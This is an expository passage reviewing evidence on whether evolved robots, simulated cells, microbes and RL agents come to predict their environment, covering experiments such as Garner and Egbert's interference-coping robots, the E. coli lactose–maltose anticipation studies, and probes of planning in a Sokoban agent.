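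The robot has two wheels and two light sensors, and its task is to reach a lamp and stay close to it. It has ten neurons: two for the sensors, two for the motors and six in between. They form a continuous-time recurrent network, in which each neuron's activity changes gradually and at its own rate. The complication is that each motor also stimulates the light sensor on its own side. If $s$ is the light falling on a sensor and $m$ is the activity of the motor beside it, between −1 and 1, the sensor neuron receives

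$$s' = (1-\lambda)\,s + \lambda\,\psi(m).$$

Garner and Egbert set $\lambda$ to 0.5. The function $\psi$ is the interference. A network that could work out $\psi(m)$ from its own motor command could recover the light exactly:

$$s = \frac{s' - \lambda\,\psi(m)}{1-\lambda}.$$

The design makes this as easy as possible. The motor neurons feed back to the six neurons in between, so information about the motor command is available where the network would need it. Networks of this type can also, in general, approximate any smooth function of time.

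The genetic algorithm evolved a population of 50 controllers. It paired them off, tested both members of each pair, and replaced the worse one with a mutated copy of the better. Fitness depended only on the robot's distance from the lamp, with later moments counting more than earlier ones.

Garner and Egbert first evolved a population without interference. Its best robot drives backwards towards the lamp and passes it on the right-hand side. The lamp suddenly enters the right sensor's view at very close range, producing a sharp spike. The robot responds by driving forwards, curving gently to the left, until the lamp is behind it and out of view, and then it backs up again. Most of this behaviour fits a simple rule of reversing when no light is visible and driving forwards when it is. They then let this population continue evolving under three kinds of interference.

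The first kind is a threshold. Interference is close to zero while a motor runs at less than half power in either direction, and close to its maximum above that. Garner and Egbert evolved five populations with it and analysed the fittest robot. Before the interference, the left motor had ranged from −0.96 to 0.10, with a median of −0.82. Afterwards it stayed between −0.42 and −0.32, so it never disturbed the left sensor. Where the lamp started decided what the right motor did:

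- From some starting positions, the robot kept the right motor just below the threshold as well. It shuffled back and forth beside the lamp as its ancestor had, only more slowly, with hardly any interference on either side.
- From others, it ran the right motor at about 0.84 and circled the lamp anticlockwise, always driving forwards. This flooded the right sensor with interference, but that sensor faced away from the lamp. The left sensor faced the lamp and stayed clean. Garner and Egbert call this keeping "one eye on the prize".

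Neither behaviour requires the network to compute what the interference would have been. Both slowed the robot, and the fitness function rewarded getting to the lamp quickly, so a controller that subtracted the interference and went on driving like its ancestor should have scored higher. Evolution produced the slower solution instead, and the researchers infer that it was much closer to the ancestor. Turning a motor down may require changing a few weights, while subtraction requires a circuit that computes $\psi(m)$ and delivers it with the right sign and size. Starting from a population that already drove well probably made the slower solution even more likely.

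The second kind of interference is the square of the motor's activity, $\psi(m) = m^2$, so the robot can't move without causing some. The evolved robot again kept its left motor in a narrow range, but its right motor surged when the lamp came into the right sensor's view. The interference from the surge added to the light signal and made the spike bigger. The robot didn't need to separate the two, because it could respond to both in the same way.

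The third kind of interference is a sine wave that runs faster the harder the motor works. Holding the motor steady doesn't help, since the wave keeps oscillating. The evolved robot handled it with a fixed setting of its sensor neurons. With enough light, their output stays at its maximum throughout the wave, but without light it reaches the maximum only at the crests, so a drop in output means darkness. This works as long as the wave is much faster than the changes in the light. The robot increased that difference by running its motors harder, which sped up the wave, and by moving past the lamp more slowly, which made the light signal last longer.

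Garner and Egbert also removed the interference from the robot that had evolved with the squared kind. It then reached the lamp from only two of twelve starting positions, and stayed there from only one. They take this as evidence that the robot had come to use its interference. The result does show that the robot depended on the interference, but a robot that predicted the interference and subtracted it would also have failed, because it would have kept subtracting interference that was no longer there. The threshold robot is clearer evidence against prediction, because its left sensor received no interference to subtract.

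Subtraction also may not have been a perfect solution throughout. The light and the interference add without loss as they enter a sensor neuron, but the neuron's output has an upper limit. The sine wave repeatedly pushes the output to that limit, and at those moments no later part of the network can recover the light level.

A likely objection is that the task was too easy. Philosophers call a task "representation-hungry" if it requires an agent to deal with what is absent, or to treat very similar inputs differently, and Garner and Egbert agree that theirs turned out not to be. They regard this as their result rather than a flaw. A robot that can choose how to move can cope with self-caused sensations without prediction, even though the task seems to require it. They add that laboratory experiments on people may make prediction look more important than it is in daily life, because a volunteer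 who may only press a finger or push a lever lacks most of the freedom that their robots exploited.

### Remembering by standing in the right place

Robots can avoid relying on memory in the same way. *Making the Environment an Informative Place* (Pezzulo and Nolfi, 2019) describes robots evolved in a maze with two successive junctions and food in one of four places. A robot earned a point for each trial in which it went directly to the food. Two green beacons in the first corridor indicated where the food was, but the robot couldn't see them from the junctions, so the obvious solution was to remember them.

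The evolved robots used a simpler method, which worked even for those whose networks had no memory. When a robot saw the beacons, it drifted towards one side of the corridor or the other, depending on their arrangement. It then kept to that line, and its position and heading at each junction determined which way it turned. The robot's position in the corridor stored the information about the beacons, and its ordinary wall sensors could detect that position at any time.

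Robots with recurrent connections used much the same method, although they could have stored the beacons internally. When the experimenters shifted them sideways shortly before a junction, they mostly steered back to the line they had been following, so they must have kept some memory of where they should be. Pezzulo and Nolfi suspect that combining this method with internal memory usually works best.

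### Measuring what a network knows beyond its sensors

It would help to have a number for how much a network contributes from its own resources. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, proposed one. Let $E$ be the state of the environment, $S$ the state of the sensors and $M$ the state of the rest of the network. Their measure $R$ is the information that $M$ shares with $E$ once $S$ is known:

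$$R = I(E;M \mid S) = H(E \mid S) - H(E \mid S, M).$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits. The first term is our uncertainty about the environment if we can read only the sensors, and the second is our uncertainty if we can read the whole network. Suppose a block is equally likely to be moving left or right and the sensors don't show which, so the first term is one bit. If one neuron's state always indicates the correct direction, $R$ is 1. If it does so 90 per cent of the time, $R$ is about 0.53. If the neuron only copies a sensor, $R$ is 0, however accurate the sensor is.

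Marstaller and colleagues applied this to a simple catching game. A block two or four units wide falls diagonally through a 20-by-20 grid. The agent moves along the bottom row and has to catch the small blocks and avoid the large ones. It looks up through four sensors with a gap in the middle, so only three of the eight patterns it can receive reveal the block's size. According to the researchers, no agent without memory can do the task. The agent has to compare what it sees at two or more moments, which also allows it to predict where the block will land.

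They evolved two kinds of network, each with four sensor nodes, two motor nodes and ten internal ones. One was an ordinary neural network with evolvable wiring. The other was a Markov brain, which consists of small logic gates that read some nodes and switch others on or off. Each agent faced all 80 combinations of starting position, size and direction. Every correct decision multiplied its score by 1.1 and every wrong one divided it by 1.1, and $R$ was not part of the score. They did 200 runs of 10,000 generations for each kind of network.

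On average, $R$ rose with fitness during evolution. It rose further in the Markov brains than in the neural networks, and the Markov brains also played better. Eighteen of the 200 runs with Markov brains ended in perfect play, while the best neural network got 77 of the 80 decisions right. As the Markov brains evolved, their next move depended less and less on their sensor readings and more on their internal nodes.

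Across the finished runs, however, brains with higher $R$ tended to be fitter only among Markov brains, where the rank correlation was 0.55. Neural networks showed no detectable relation (−0.10). Marstaller and colleagues speculate that neural networks of this type have difficulty storing states. Their method of calculating $R$ may also have contributed, because they first rounded each neuron's activity to 0 or 1, which can only lose information. If a neuron stored "left" and "right" as two levels of activity that round to the same value, the measure would miss the difference. They argue that rounding introduces no bias, but their argument holds for fine gradations, not for two levels.

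$R$ measures memory more directly than it measures prediction. The environmental facts used to calculate it are all about the present: whether the sensors detect the block, which side it is on, how big it is and which way it is moving. The direction of motion is predictive information, like the ball's stored velocity in Pong, but a network could store it without computing where the block will land. Some of $R$ may not reflect useful memory, because signals in these networks take a time step to pass through a gate, so even a simple reflex leaves a trace of the previous sensor reading in the nodes, which adds to $R$.

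The maze robots show a different limitation of $R$, which does not detect information that a robot stores through its position in the corridor. In a network without memory, the internal state depends entirely on the current sensor readings, so $R$ is exactly zero. Yet robots with such networks "remembered" the beacons well enough to find the food. The information was in $S$, because each robot had positioned itself so that its sensors would supply it.

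What evolves inside an agent seems to depend on the demands of its task. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) measured a different property in similar evolved agents, the degree to which their parts work as an integrated whole. This integration increased during evolution, and increased most in environments that required the agent to remember a sequence. *Selection for Representation in Higher-Order Adaptation* (2015) is more sceptical, arguing that artificial evolution does not in general produce representational cognition. It proposes that what is missing is selection for the ability to *learn*. Part of the disagreement is probably over what counts as representation. $R$ counts any information a network has about its surroundings that its sensors currently lack, and a stricter definition would exclude many of the networks that score well on $R$.

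### Predictable activity is not prediction

Kwon and Choe, in *Internal State Predictability as an Evolutionary Precursor of Self-Awareness and Agency*, asked a similar-sounding but quite different question: whether an agent benefits if its own internal activity is *easy to predict*.

Researchers evolved about 130 controllers to balance a pole on a cart that could move in any direction on a plane. Each controller had three hidden neurons with recurrent connections. A controller succeeded if it kept the pole up for 5,000 steps, or 50 seconds. For each successful controller, they trained a separate network to forecast each hidden neuron's next value from its last four values. They counted a forecast as correct if it missed by less than a tenth of that neuron's range. On average, 96 per cent of forecasts were correct for the ten most predictable controllers, compared with 32 per cent for the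 ten least predictable.

Both groups of controllers had mastered the original task, in which the pole started about half a degree from vertical in each direction. Kwon and Choe then started the pole at about 4 degrees in one direction and 3 in the other. The controllers with predictable activity generally kept it upright for longer.

The outside network makes the forecasts in this experiment. Their accuracy shows that a controller's activity is smooth, but a smooth controller need not predict anything. The inputs included every position, angle and velocity, so these agents didn't need a memory. Smoothness might go with steadier control. A network whose neurons jump abruptly between extremes may barely keep the pole balanced, and fail when the pole starts further from upright. Kwon and Choe checked whether predictable activity only reflected simpler behaviour, and found some agents with smooth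 activity and complicated movements, and others with less smooth activity and simple movements. But they compared only the two extremes of predictability, with ten controllers in each.

The spread among controllers is more relevant to what selection discovers than the comparison is. Controllers that had all passed the same test ranged from almost wholly predictable to mostly unpredictable. The test favoured neither, so a controller's predictability was a matter of chance, and it became important only when the conditions changed. A forward model might likewise arise in some lineages and not in others, make no difference to the score, and prove useful in a task that nobody had selected for.

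### What each robot could do instead

The six tasks differ in what information the robot lacked and in how else it could get by.

| Study | What the robot lacked | Alternative to a forecast | What evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziemke and colleagues | all readings, while blindfolded | counting steps round a fixed circuit | invented readings that keep count |
| Gigliotta and colleagues | readings during blind phases | possibly a rhythm for each context | internal states that fit the next action |
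| Garner and Egbert | which part of a reading it had caused | moving so that the interference did no harm | changed movement |
| Pezzulo and Nolfi | sight of the beacons at the junctions | keeping to one side of the corridor | position as memory, with some internal correction |
| Marstaller and colleagues | the block's size and direction | none without memory | internal memory, with fitness tied to $R$ in one architecture |
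| Kwon and Choe | nothing | reacting to the full state | smooth and jittery controllers alike |

A robot with working sensors can use its movements to change what it will sense next, and this was enough for the light-seeking and maze tasks. A blindfolded robot learns nothing from moving, so its guidance has to come from inside. Internal substitutes for the senses evolved in the blindfolded robots, but selection shaped them only as far as the behaviour required, and a regular corridor required little.

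The experiments being compared used different robots, networks and fitness functions, so any of these could explain the difference in results. Garner and Egbert describe an experiment by Beer and Williams that comes closer to isolating the cause. An evolved robot had to remember a cue and compare a later object with it. When the robot could move while the cue was present, it stored the cue in its position. Its neurons retained the information only when the researchers prevented it from moving.

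The same could be done with the light seeker. An experimenter could dictate the motor commands, so that the robot could not influence the interference, and reward it only for signalling how bright the lamp is. If the network then evolved to subtract the squared interference, the robot's freedom to move would have made subtraction unnecessary before. If it still didn't, the obstacle would more likely be that random mutation rarely assembles such a circuit, even when the task requires one.

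## Anticipation in simulated gene networks and in microbes

Evolved robots often avoided the need to predict by moving differently. A bacterium in a gut has little control over what it meets next, but its lineage tends to meet the same things in the same order. A cell that switches on the right genes early can start growing while its competitors are still adjusting. It needs only a regulatory link through which one event triggers the response to the next, so it can do this without neurons. Such links evolved in simulated cells, and there is good evidence that natural selection maintained at least one in real bacteria.

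### Simulated cells that harvest food on time

Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, simulated cells whose genes, RNAs and proteins switch one another on and off. Mutations change reaction rates, rewire links, and duplicate or delete parts. A "response protein" harvests food but takes a lot of energy to make. A cell that saves enough energy divides, and its copy replaces the cell with the least energy.

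The cells evolved in nine environments, and high-fitness cells appeared in all of them, though not in every run. In one of the hardest, food arrived shortly after either of two signals, S1 or S2, but not when the two came together. The researchers defined fitness as the correlation between the amount of food, $R_t$, and the amount of response protein, $P_t$:

$$F = \frac{\sum_t (R_t-\bar R)(P_t-\bar P)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (R_t-\bar R)^2\,\sum_t (P_t-\bar P)^2}}.$$

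Suppose that in a cycle of five steps the signal comes at step 2 and the food at step 3. A cell that makes the protein only at step 3 scores 1. A cell that reacts to the signal by making the protein only at step 2 scores −0.25. A cell that makes it at both steps scores 0.61. The cells compete for energy rather than this score, but this favours much the same behaviour, because making the protein uses energy and the protein harvests none when there is no food.

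The fittest cell's network had 31 links, of which 11 were essential. When S1 appears alone, it works like this:

1. S1 makes the cell produce a protein called P2.
2. P2 switches on the gene for P1, an inactive form of the response protein. It also stops P1 from becoming active, so P1 accumulates.
3. When S1 ends, P2 breaks down quickly and no longer holds P1 back.
4. P1 turns into the response protein in time for the food.

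S2 works similarly through another protein. When both signals are present, each disables the protein the other relies on, and the cell makes no response protein.

P1 builds up before the food arrives, and only when food is coming, so the stored P1 is predictive information and arguably a forecast. The lineage that evolved this design went about 1,100 rounds without a stable response, then reached a correlation above 0.8, fell back to a worse design, and reached its final form only after a gene duplicated.

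But the fitness rule comes close to rewarding prediction directly. The network's inputs are the signals, not the food, so a cell that only reacts to them will respond before the food arrives. If we treat the level of response protein as a forecast of food, fitness is a standard measure of the forecast's accuracy. The simulation therefore shows that random mutation can build a timing mechanism when the score depends on timing. It is much weaker evidence about tasks such as car racing, where prediction helps but isn't itself scored.

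### Warmth before the loss of oxygen

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* warms to 37°C as soon as it enters a mammal's mouth and runs short of oxygen later, in the gut. Tagkopoulos and colleagues reasoned that if the bacterium treats warmth as a sign that oxygen will fall, warming alone should trigger part of its low-oxygen response.

When temperature and oxygen were controlled separately, warming the cells from 25°C to 37°C changed gene activity across the genome in a similar way to removing oxygen, with a correlation of 0.39. The warmed cells turned down their genes for aerobic respiration even though they still had plenty of oxygen, which makes little sense as a response to warmth alone.

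Overlapping responses can also evolve because they make a network robust when individual genes are inaccurate. In *Entangled gene regulatory networks with cooperative expression endow robust adaptive responses* (2020), simulated networks evolved similar gene responses to every input signal for this reason. That explanation fits *E. coli* less well, since its response to low oxygen hardly resembled its responses to ultraviolet light (−0.06) or to osmotic stress (0.11).

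The link runs both ways, which is a bigger difficulty. Removing oxygen also switched on heat-shock genes, although in the gut the warming has already happened by the time oxygen drops. Tagkopoulos and colleagues suggest that the bacterium uses the two signals together to confirm its present surroundings. If so, some of the overlap comes from recognizing the gut rather than predicting what comes next.

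The researchers then reversed the natural order, so that oxygen rose and fell 40 minutes after the temperature did. In fewer than a hundred generations, growth in the warm, oxygen-rich phase became more than 50 per cent faster. Sixteen minutes after warming, the correlation with the low-oxygen response was 0.53 in the ancestors and 0.19 in the evolved bacteria.

So the link is not a biochemical necessity, but this doesn't show that it evolved as a prediction. In the reversed environment, the old link shut down aerobic respiration shortly before oxygen arrived, and selection would remove such a harmful response whatever its origin. Tagkopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some other regularity in the wild may have produced the link.

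### Lactose before maltose

Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, looked for links that run only from the earlier event to the later one. Amir Mitchell's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning* (2009), sets out three criteria for calling such a response an adaptation:

- Meeting the first stimulus improves fitness under the second, but not the other way round.
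- Unrelated stimuli do not give the same benefit.
- Preparing early is costly, or at least useless, while only the first stimulus is present.

In the gut, *E. coli* meets the sugar lactose roughly three hours before another sugar, maltose. Mitchell found that lactose partly switched on the genes for using maltose, by about 37 per cent of their maximum activity. Maltose had no effect on the lactose genes.

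To measure fitness, Mitchell grew one culture on glycerol with lactose and another on glycerol alone, then moved equal numbers of cells from each into maltose. A few hours later, the population that had met lactose was about 4 per cent larger. Lactose is also food, but in a control that moved the cells back to glycerol, the advantage was only 1 per cent. Reversing the order of the sugars gave no advantage, and neither did starting with galactose or sucrose. A difference of 3 per cent sounds small, but at that rate the prepared cells would double their numbers relative to the others in about 23 passages through the gut. (As the review *Biological Prescience* (2021) notes, the study did not directly measure how quickly the cells made the maltose enzymes. The head start is an inference from gene activity and growth.)

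For the third criterion, Mitchell examined three lines of *E. coli* that had grown for 500 generations with lactose but no maltose. In all three, lactose now activated the maltose genes much less. The bacteria could still grow on maltose, and their maltose genes still responded to it, but exposure to lactose first no longer gave them an advantage.

### Why the loss is evidence

Mitchell's simplest model of the costs and benefits explains why this loss matters. Let $p$ be the chance that maltose follows lactose, $B$ the benefit of being ready for it, $C$ the cost of preparing when it does come, and $C'$ the cost of a false alarm. Compared with a cell that waits for maltose, a cell that prepares early gains

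$$\Delta F = p\,(B-C) - (1-p)\,C'.$$

When maltose never comes, $p=0$ and the cell loses $C'$. If $C'$ is zero, selection does not act against the link. If $C'$ is above zero, the link should disappear, and since the wild strain has it, something in the natural environment must have compensated for the loss.

A link that doesn't slow growth could also decay by chance, but not this fast. Suppose one cell division in a million breaks the link. If this makes no difference to growth, about 0.05 per cent of cells will have lost it after 500 generations. If it speeds up growth by 4 per cent per generation, the ratio of mutants to other cells grows by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, and the mutants take over. Chance is even less likely to be the explanation because three separate lines lost the link.

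Side effects are harder to rule out. A mutation that improves growth on lactose might also break the link, even if the link did no harm. *Evolution of haploid and diploid populations* (2023) reports strong side effects of this kind in yeast that had adapted to one environment for up to 440 generations and were then exposed to others. The three parallel losses could all come from the same side effect, because separate populations often adapt to the same conditions in similar ways, as *Convergent genetic adaptation of Escherichia coli in minimal media* (2024) describes. A harmless mutation can also spread because it is in the same genome as a useful one.

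The best control would be further lines that grow on lactose *followed by maltose* for the same 500 generations. If they kept the link, adaptation to lactose could not be what destroyed it. Mitchell had no such lines. The loss also can't identify what the link was good for, since it shows only that keeping it was costly. The case is strong because a separate experiment found a benefit in just the situation where the gut would provide one. (The same test could help with artificial agents, whose environments are easier to change.)

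### Yeast and the stresses of winemaking

During fermentation, wine yeast encounters heat and then rising alcohol. When the sugar runs out, the cells switch to respiration and undergo oxidative stress, which is damage from reactive oxygen. Mitchell exposed yeast to a mild dose of one stress, which about half the cells survived, and then to a severe dose of another, which only about 0.5 per cent would survive on its own. If the two stresses acted independently, about 0.25 per cent of the cells would survive both. Fold protection is the actual survival rate divided by this expected rate.

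| Pair of stresses | Natural order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, then oxidative stress | 45.5 | 1.5 |
| Alcohol, then oxidative stress | 28.7 | below 0.1 |
| Heat, then alcohol | 4.0 | 3.1 |

With 45.5-fold protection, about 11 per cent of the cells survive instead of 0.25 per cent. The first two pairs are very lopsided, in the direction expected from anticipation. The third is only slightly lopsided and looks more like a general stress response.

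Heat might also cause some oxidative damage directly, in which case the yeast would only be responding to present conditions. *Thoughts on the evolution of Core Environmental Responses in yeasts* (2020) finds this explanation insufficient, partly because heat does not trigger the oxidative response in the related yeast *Candida albicans*. Mitchell's deletion experiment also counts against it. Of 29 strains that each lacked one gene that heat switches on early, 19 survived oxidative stress less well, but none was significantly more sensitive to heat. The test used mild heat, though, so it could have missed a small benefit of these genes under heat stress.

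Mitchell speculated that *C. albicans* might prepare for attack by its host's immune cells. *Glucose-enhanced oxidative stress resistance* (2023) has since described such a response, in which glucose makes the fungus more resistant to oxidative stress and improves its fitness during systemic infection. *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* (2015) found that yeast can also prepare for its preferred nutrient to run out, using a low or falling supply as the cue.

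### Evolving a new association

These studies infer a link's history from its present effects. Watching a new link evolve would be more direct. Mitchell tried this by giving *E. coli* maltose before either a heat shock or lactose, for 113 cycles over nearly four months, but no link appeared. Instead, the bacteria became better at growing on glycerol, their background food, and those exposed to heat became more resistant to it whether or not maltose came first. This permanent resistance made anticipating the heat much less useful.

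*Adaptive Prediction Emerges Over Short Evolutionary Time Scales* (2017) blocked that way out. In this experiment, yeast repeatedly met caffeine, which was harmless, followed by a dose of the toxin 5-FOA. Between exposures, the cells had to make their own uracil, a requirement that eliminated mutants with permanent resistance to the toxin. Within 50 to 150 generations, the yeast had evolved to prepare for the toxin on meeting caffeine. This is the clearest laboratory evidence here that selection for growth and survival can create an anticipatory link as well as maintain one. It also suggests that what the experimenter rules out matters as much as the regularity itself. (*Autophagy as a Mechanism for Adaptive Prediction-Mediated Emergence of Drug Resistance* (2021) explores a medical consequence, that preparing for a drug may keep cells alive long enough to evolve lasting resistance.)

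Other experiments have varied how predictable the environment is. In *Phenotypic plasticity evolves at multiple biological levels in response to environmental predictability* (2023), a microalga evolved for about 500 generations while the salinity changed twice a week. The treatments were designed so that each salinity would account for none, 25 per cent or 81 per cent of the variation in the next. Algae exposed to unpredictable changes evolved to adjust their form and gene activity less. *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation* (2025) found that fruit flies evolved better survival at high temperatures when the fluctuations were predictable, and changes in reproduction when they were random. Predictability affects what evolves, but a trait such as greater heat tolerance does not forecast any particular event.

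### Matching the odds

A link from lactose to maltose says only that one follows the other. Omer, Mazzarisi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary learning of microbial populations in partially predictable environments*, show mathematically how a lineage could also come to encode the odds. In their model, a microbe growing on food $b$ reserves some of its protein for other foods, and $q_{a|b}$ is the share of this reserve that suits food $a$. When the food changes to $a$, growth resumes after a delay of

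$$T = c - \tau\log q_{a|b},$$

where $\tau$ sets how quickly the cell adjusts and $c$ does not depend on the shares. If $a$ follows $b$ with probability $w_{a|b}$, the average delay is

$$c - \tau\sum_a w_{a|b}\log q_{a|b},$$

which is smallest when every share equals the matching probability. Suppose one food follows 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent. An even split adds $0.69\tau$ to the delay, a 70:30 split adds $0.61\tau$, and betting 95 per cent on the likelier food adds $0.93\tau$.

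Selection in this model favours the strain that uses up its food fastest on average, without explicitly scoring the strain's forecasts. Yet the sum above is also the logarithmic loss, a standard penalty for inaccurate probability forecasts. Working out what determines success can therefore show that a reward with no explicit term for prediction contains an implicit one.

The exact match depends on the assumed formula for the delay and on the foods being equally good. If some foods allow faster growth, the best reserve gives them shares larger than their probabilities. Omer and colleagues also assume that all cells of a strain behave alike and that mutations can adjust every share separately, though real regulatory networks are more limited.

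Even a perfect match would not be a forward model in the sense used for the racing driver, because the probabilities describe which food follows which, not how the cell's own actions would change what comes next. The lactose link and the simulated cells' timing mechanism don't represent the effects of the cell's actions either. In the Weizmann Institute's *It Pays to Plan Ahead* (2009), Yitzhak Pilpel, who supervised Mitchell's work, compares the microbes to Pavlov's dogs, with evolution over many generations in place of conditioning. Unlike a dog, which can unlearn the bell within its lifetime, a bacterium with the lactose link keeps preparing for maltose even if it never comes. The response fades only as mutants without the link replace the bacteria that have it.

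## Whether evolution differs from gradient training on the same reward

The game players, robots and microbes discussed so far all came from natural or artificial selection. But if predicting raises an agent's score, any method that raises the score might produce agents that predict, and the theorems about competent agents hold for any optimiser. The obvious comparison is gradient-based reinforcement learning. Two groups have looked inside agents trained this way with no loss for predicting observations, and their evidence is better than any yet available for the evolved car-racing and Doom agents.

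### A plan inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. It sees the whole board, so it doesn't need to remember anything hidden, but it does need to look ahead. Its network has three recurrent layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and runs three rounds of computation before each move. The agent learned from 250 million moves and has no separate model of the game.

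Bush and colleagues first trained linear probes on the 32 numbers for each square. One probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both answers depend on the rest of the game. The probes did far better than similar probes trained directly on the board, so they weren't just computing the answers from the position.

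When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they mostly formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some examples, the agent started with a short route that wouldn't work and then replaced it with a longer one. When the agent had to wait five steps before its first move, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded routes became more accurate.

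They then changed the plan to see whether the behaviour followed. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. To the activity $g$ at each square of the short route, they added the probe's own vector for "never":

$$g' = g + w_{\text{never}}$$

At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction they wanted the agent to take. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

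| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | With random vectors | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely from vector to vector. Disturbing the short route in almost any way may sometimes be enough to send the agent along the long one. The result is clearest at the last layer, where the probe's vectors usually made the agent push the box the long way and random vectors almost never did.

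This is good evidence of a plan. The internal activity specifies future actions and their effects on the boxes, and the agent acts on it. It also comes close to predictive dynamics, because in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the decoded route changed to fit the edit. It is weaker evidence of a forward model, because the probes decode what will happen if the agent follows its plan, not what would happen after an arbitrary action. The network must encode something about the effects of pushes, or the agent could not reject a route that fails, but nobody has isolated the part that does so. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning whether or not it uses an explicit model to predict consequences.

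The architecture also helped. Each square of the board has its own place in the network, and the repeated rounds of computation suit a step-by-step search. (Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a more ordinary network without recurrence, so the design may not be essential.)

### A map inside a blind navigator

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind agents to cross simulated copies of real houses. Each agent gets the position of its goal and its own position and heading. It can go forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees or stop, and it can only find a wall by bumping into it. Its memory is a general-purpose recurrent network with no built-in layout for a map. The reward at each step is the reduction in walking distance to the goal, minus a small constant, and the agent gets a bonus for stopping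 in the right place.

In houses it had never visited, the agent reached the goal 95.1 per cent of the time. Its path efficiency, which counts failures as zero, was 62.9 per cent of the best possible. A simple rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets scored 46 per cent, even with an oracle to choose the better direction along each wall. The agent almost always failed without memory, and its performance improved with longer memory, up to about a thousand steps.

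To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues let one agent finish its trip, copied its final memory into a second agent at the original starting point, and trained the second agent to make the same trip. The second agent's efficiency was 85.0 per cent, and it often skipped the first agent's detours or went through places the first agent had never been. The memory accounts for only part of this improvement, since a second agent with a blank memory already reached about 72 per cent. The test also left out trips that the first agent had failed, which makes it easier. Memory from an untrained network that had followed the same path was no better than a blank one. A separate decoder could also draw a floor plan from the trained memory that overlapped the true one by 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for the untrained memory.

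So this agent has a *state representation*, a record of where it has been and where there is free space. Because walls don't move, this record contains predictive information about which moves will end in a collision. There is little evidence for anything more, and no experiment here shows a plan or a forward model. Decoders could estimate the agent's position ten steps ahead better than chance, but not much further ahead. In another test, a second agent given a copy of this memory but no position readings could often complete trips of up to 5 metres. The second agent must have worked out where its actions had taken it, but it had learned to do that in its own training, so the first agent's memory need not have contained the dynamics.

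The results depended heavily on what the agent could observe, as they did for the evolved agents. When Wijmans and colleagues repeated the floor-plan test on an agent with a depth camera, the trained memory gave better plans than the untrained memory on one measure and slightly worse plans on the other. They suspect that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution. Blind agents trained in a single house with fixed coordinates didn't need to explore either. They memorized the shortest paths and failed completely in any other house.

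### A prediction loss that evolution lacks

These agents are an imperfect control for evolution because their training requires them to predict future reward, though not their next observation. Wijmans and colleagues' network has a second output that estimates future reward, and training corrects this estimate by gradient descent through the memory that both outputs share. The Sokoban agent was trained in the same general way.

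This matters a lot for the blind agent. Its reward is progress along the shortest walkable path, and forecasting that reward well requires information about roughly where the walls are. The loss for the reward estimate may therefore have directly encouraged the agent to form a map, and an evolved navigator would not have that loss. A fairer gradient-trained comparison would drop the reward estimate and use only the total reward, though learning would probably be much slower.

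Few studies directly compare evolution and gradient training on the same control task. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), a genetic algorithm and gradient descent each trained networks to balance a pole. Networks from the two methods behaved significantly alike, though slightly less alike than networks trained by the same method. But the comparison covered only behavior, and controllers with very different internal models of the physics can balance a pole.

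### How far apart the two methods are

Theory gives some reason to expect evolution strategies to produce the same results as gradient training. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) proves that, as the number of candidates grows, the update approaches an estimate of the gradient made by perturbing the weights and measuring how the score changes. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* shows that in very large networks, the average update approaches the true gradient of the fitness if the fitness is smooth near the current weights and the noise scale $\sigma$ is small enough. The noise condition is strict, because a random perturbation of $d$ weights has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which must shrink towards zero as $d$ grows.

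In that limit, an evolution strategy and gradient ascent on the same fitness would take the same steps and find the same features. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compared the two kinds of gradient on handwritten digits and used a stand-in based on ordinary gradient descent to predict how well an evolution strategy would do with a given population size. Their success suggests that an evolution strategy behaves largely like a noisy gradient method. These results don't cover genetic algorithms like Risi and Stanley's, which keep and copy individuals. Real evolution strategies also use finite noise and often small populations, so they could differ from gradient ascent in several ways.

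An evolutionary algorithm can give an agent one score for its whole lifetime of behaviour, so it could in principle favour a trait whose benefit comes much later. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses an evolution strategy for a related reason. Its reward depends on two separate outputs of a language model, an answer to a question and an answer about the model's own knowledge. The paper says standard gradient methods cannot directly optimise the match between the two. This seems too strong, since reinforcement learning could give both answers the same joint score.

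The blind navigators are also evidence that agents can develop long memories without a whole-lifetime score. Wijmans and colleagues collected experience for each update in stretches of 256 steps, yet the agents used information from roughly the past thousand steps. A single lifetime score also has the drawback that it doesn't show which of a thousand actions earned it.

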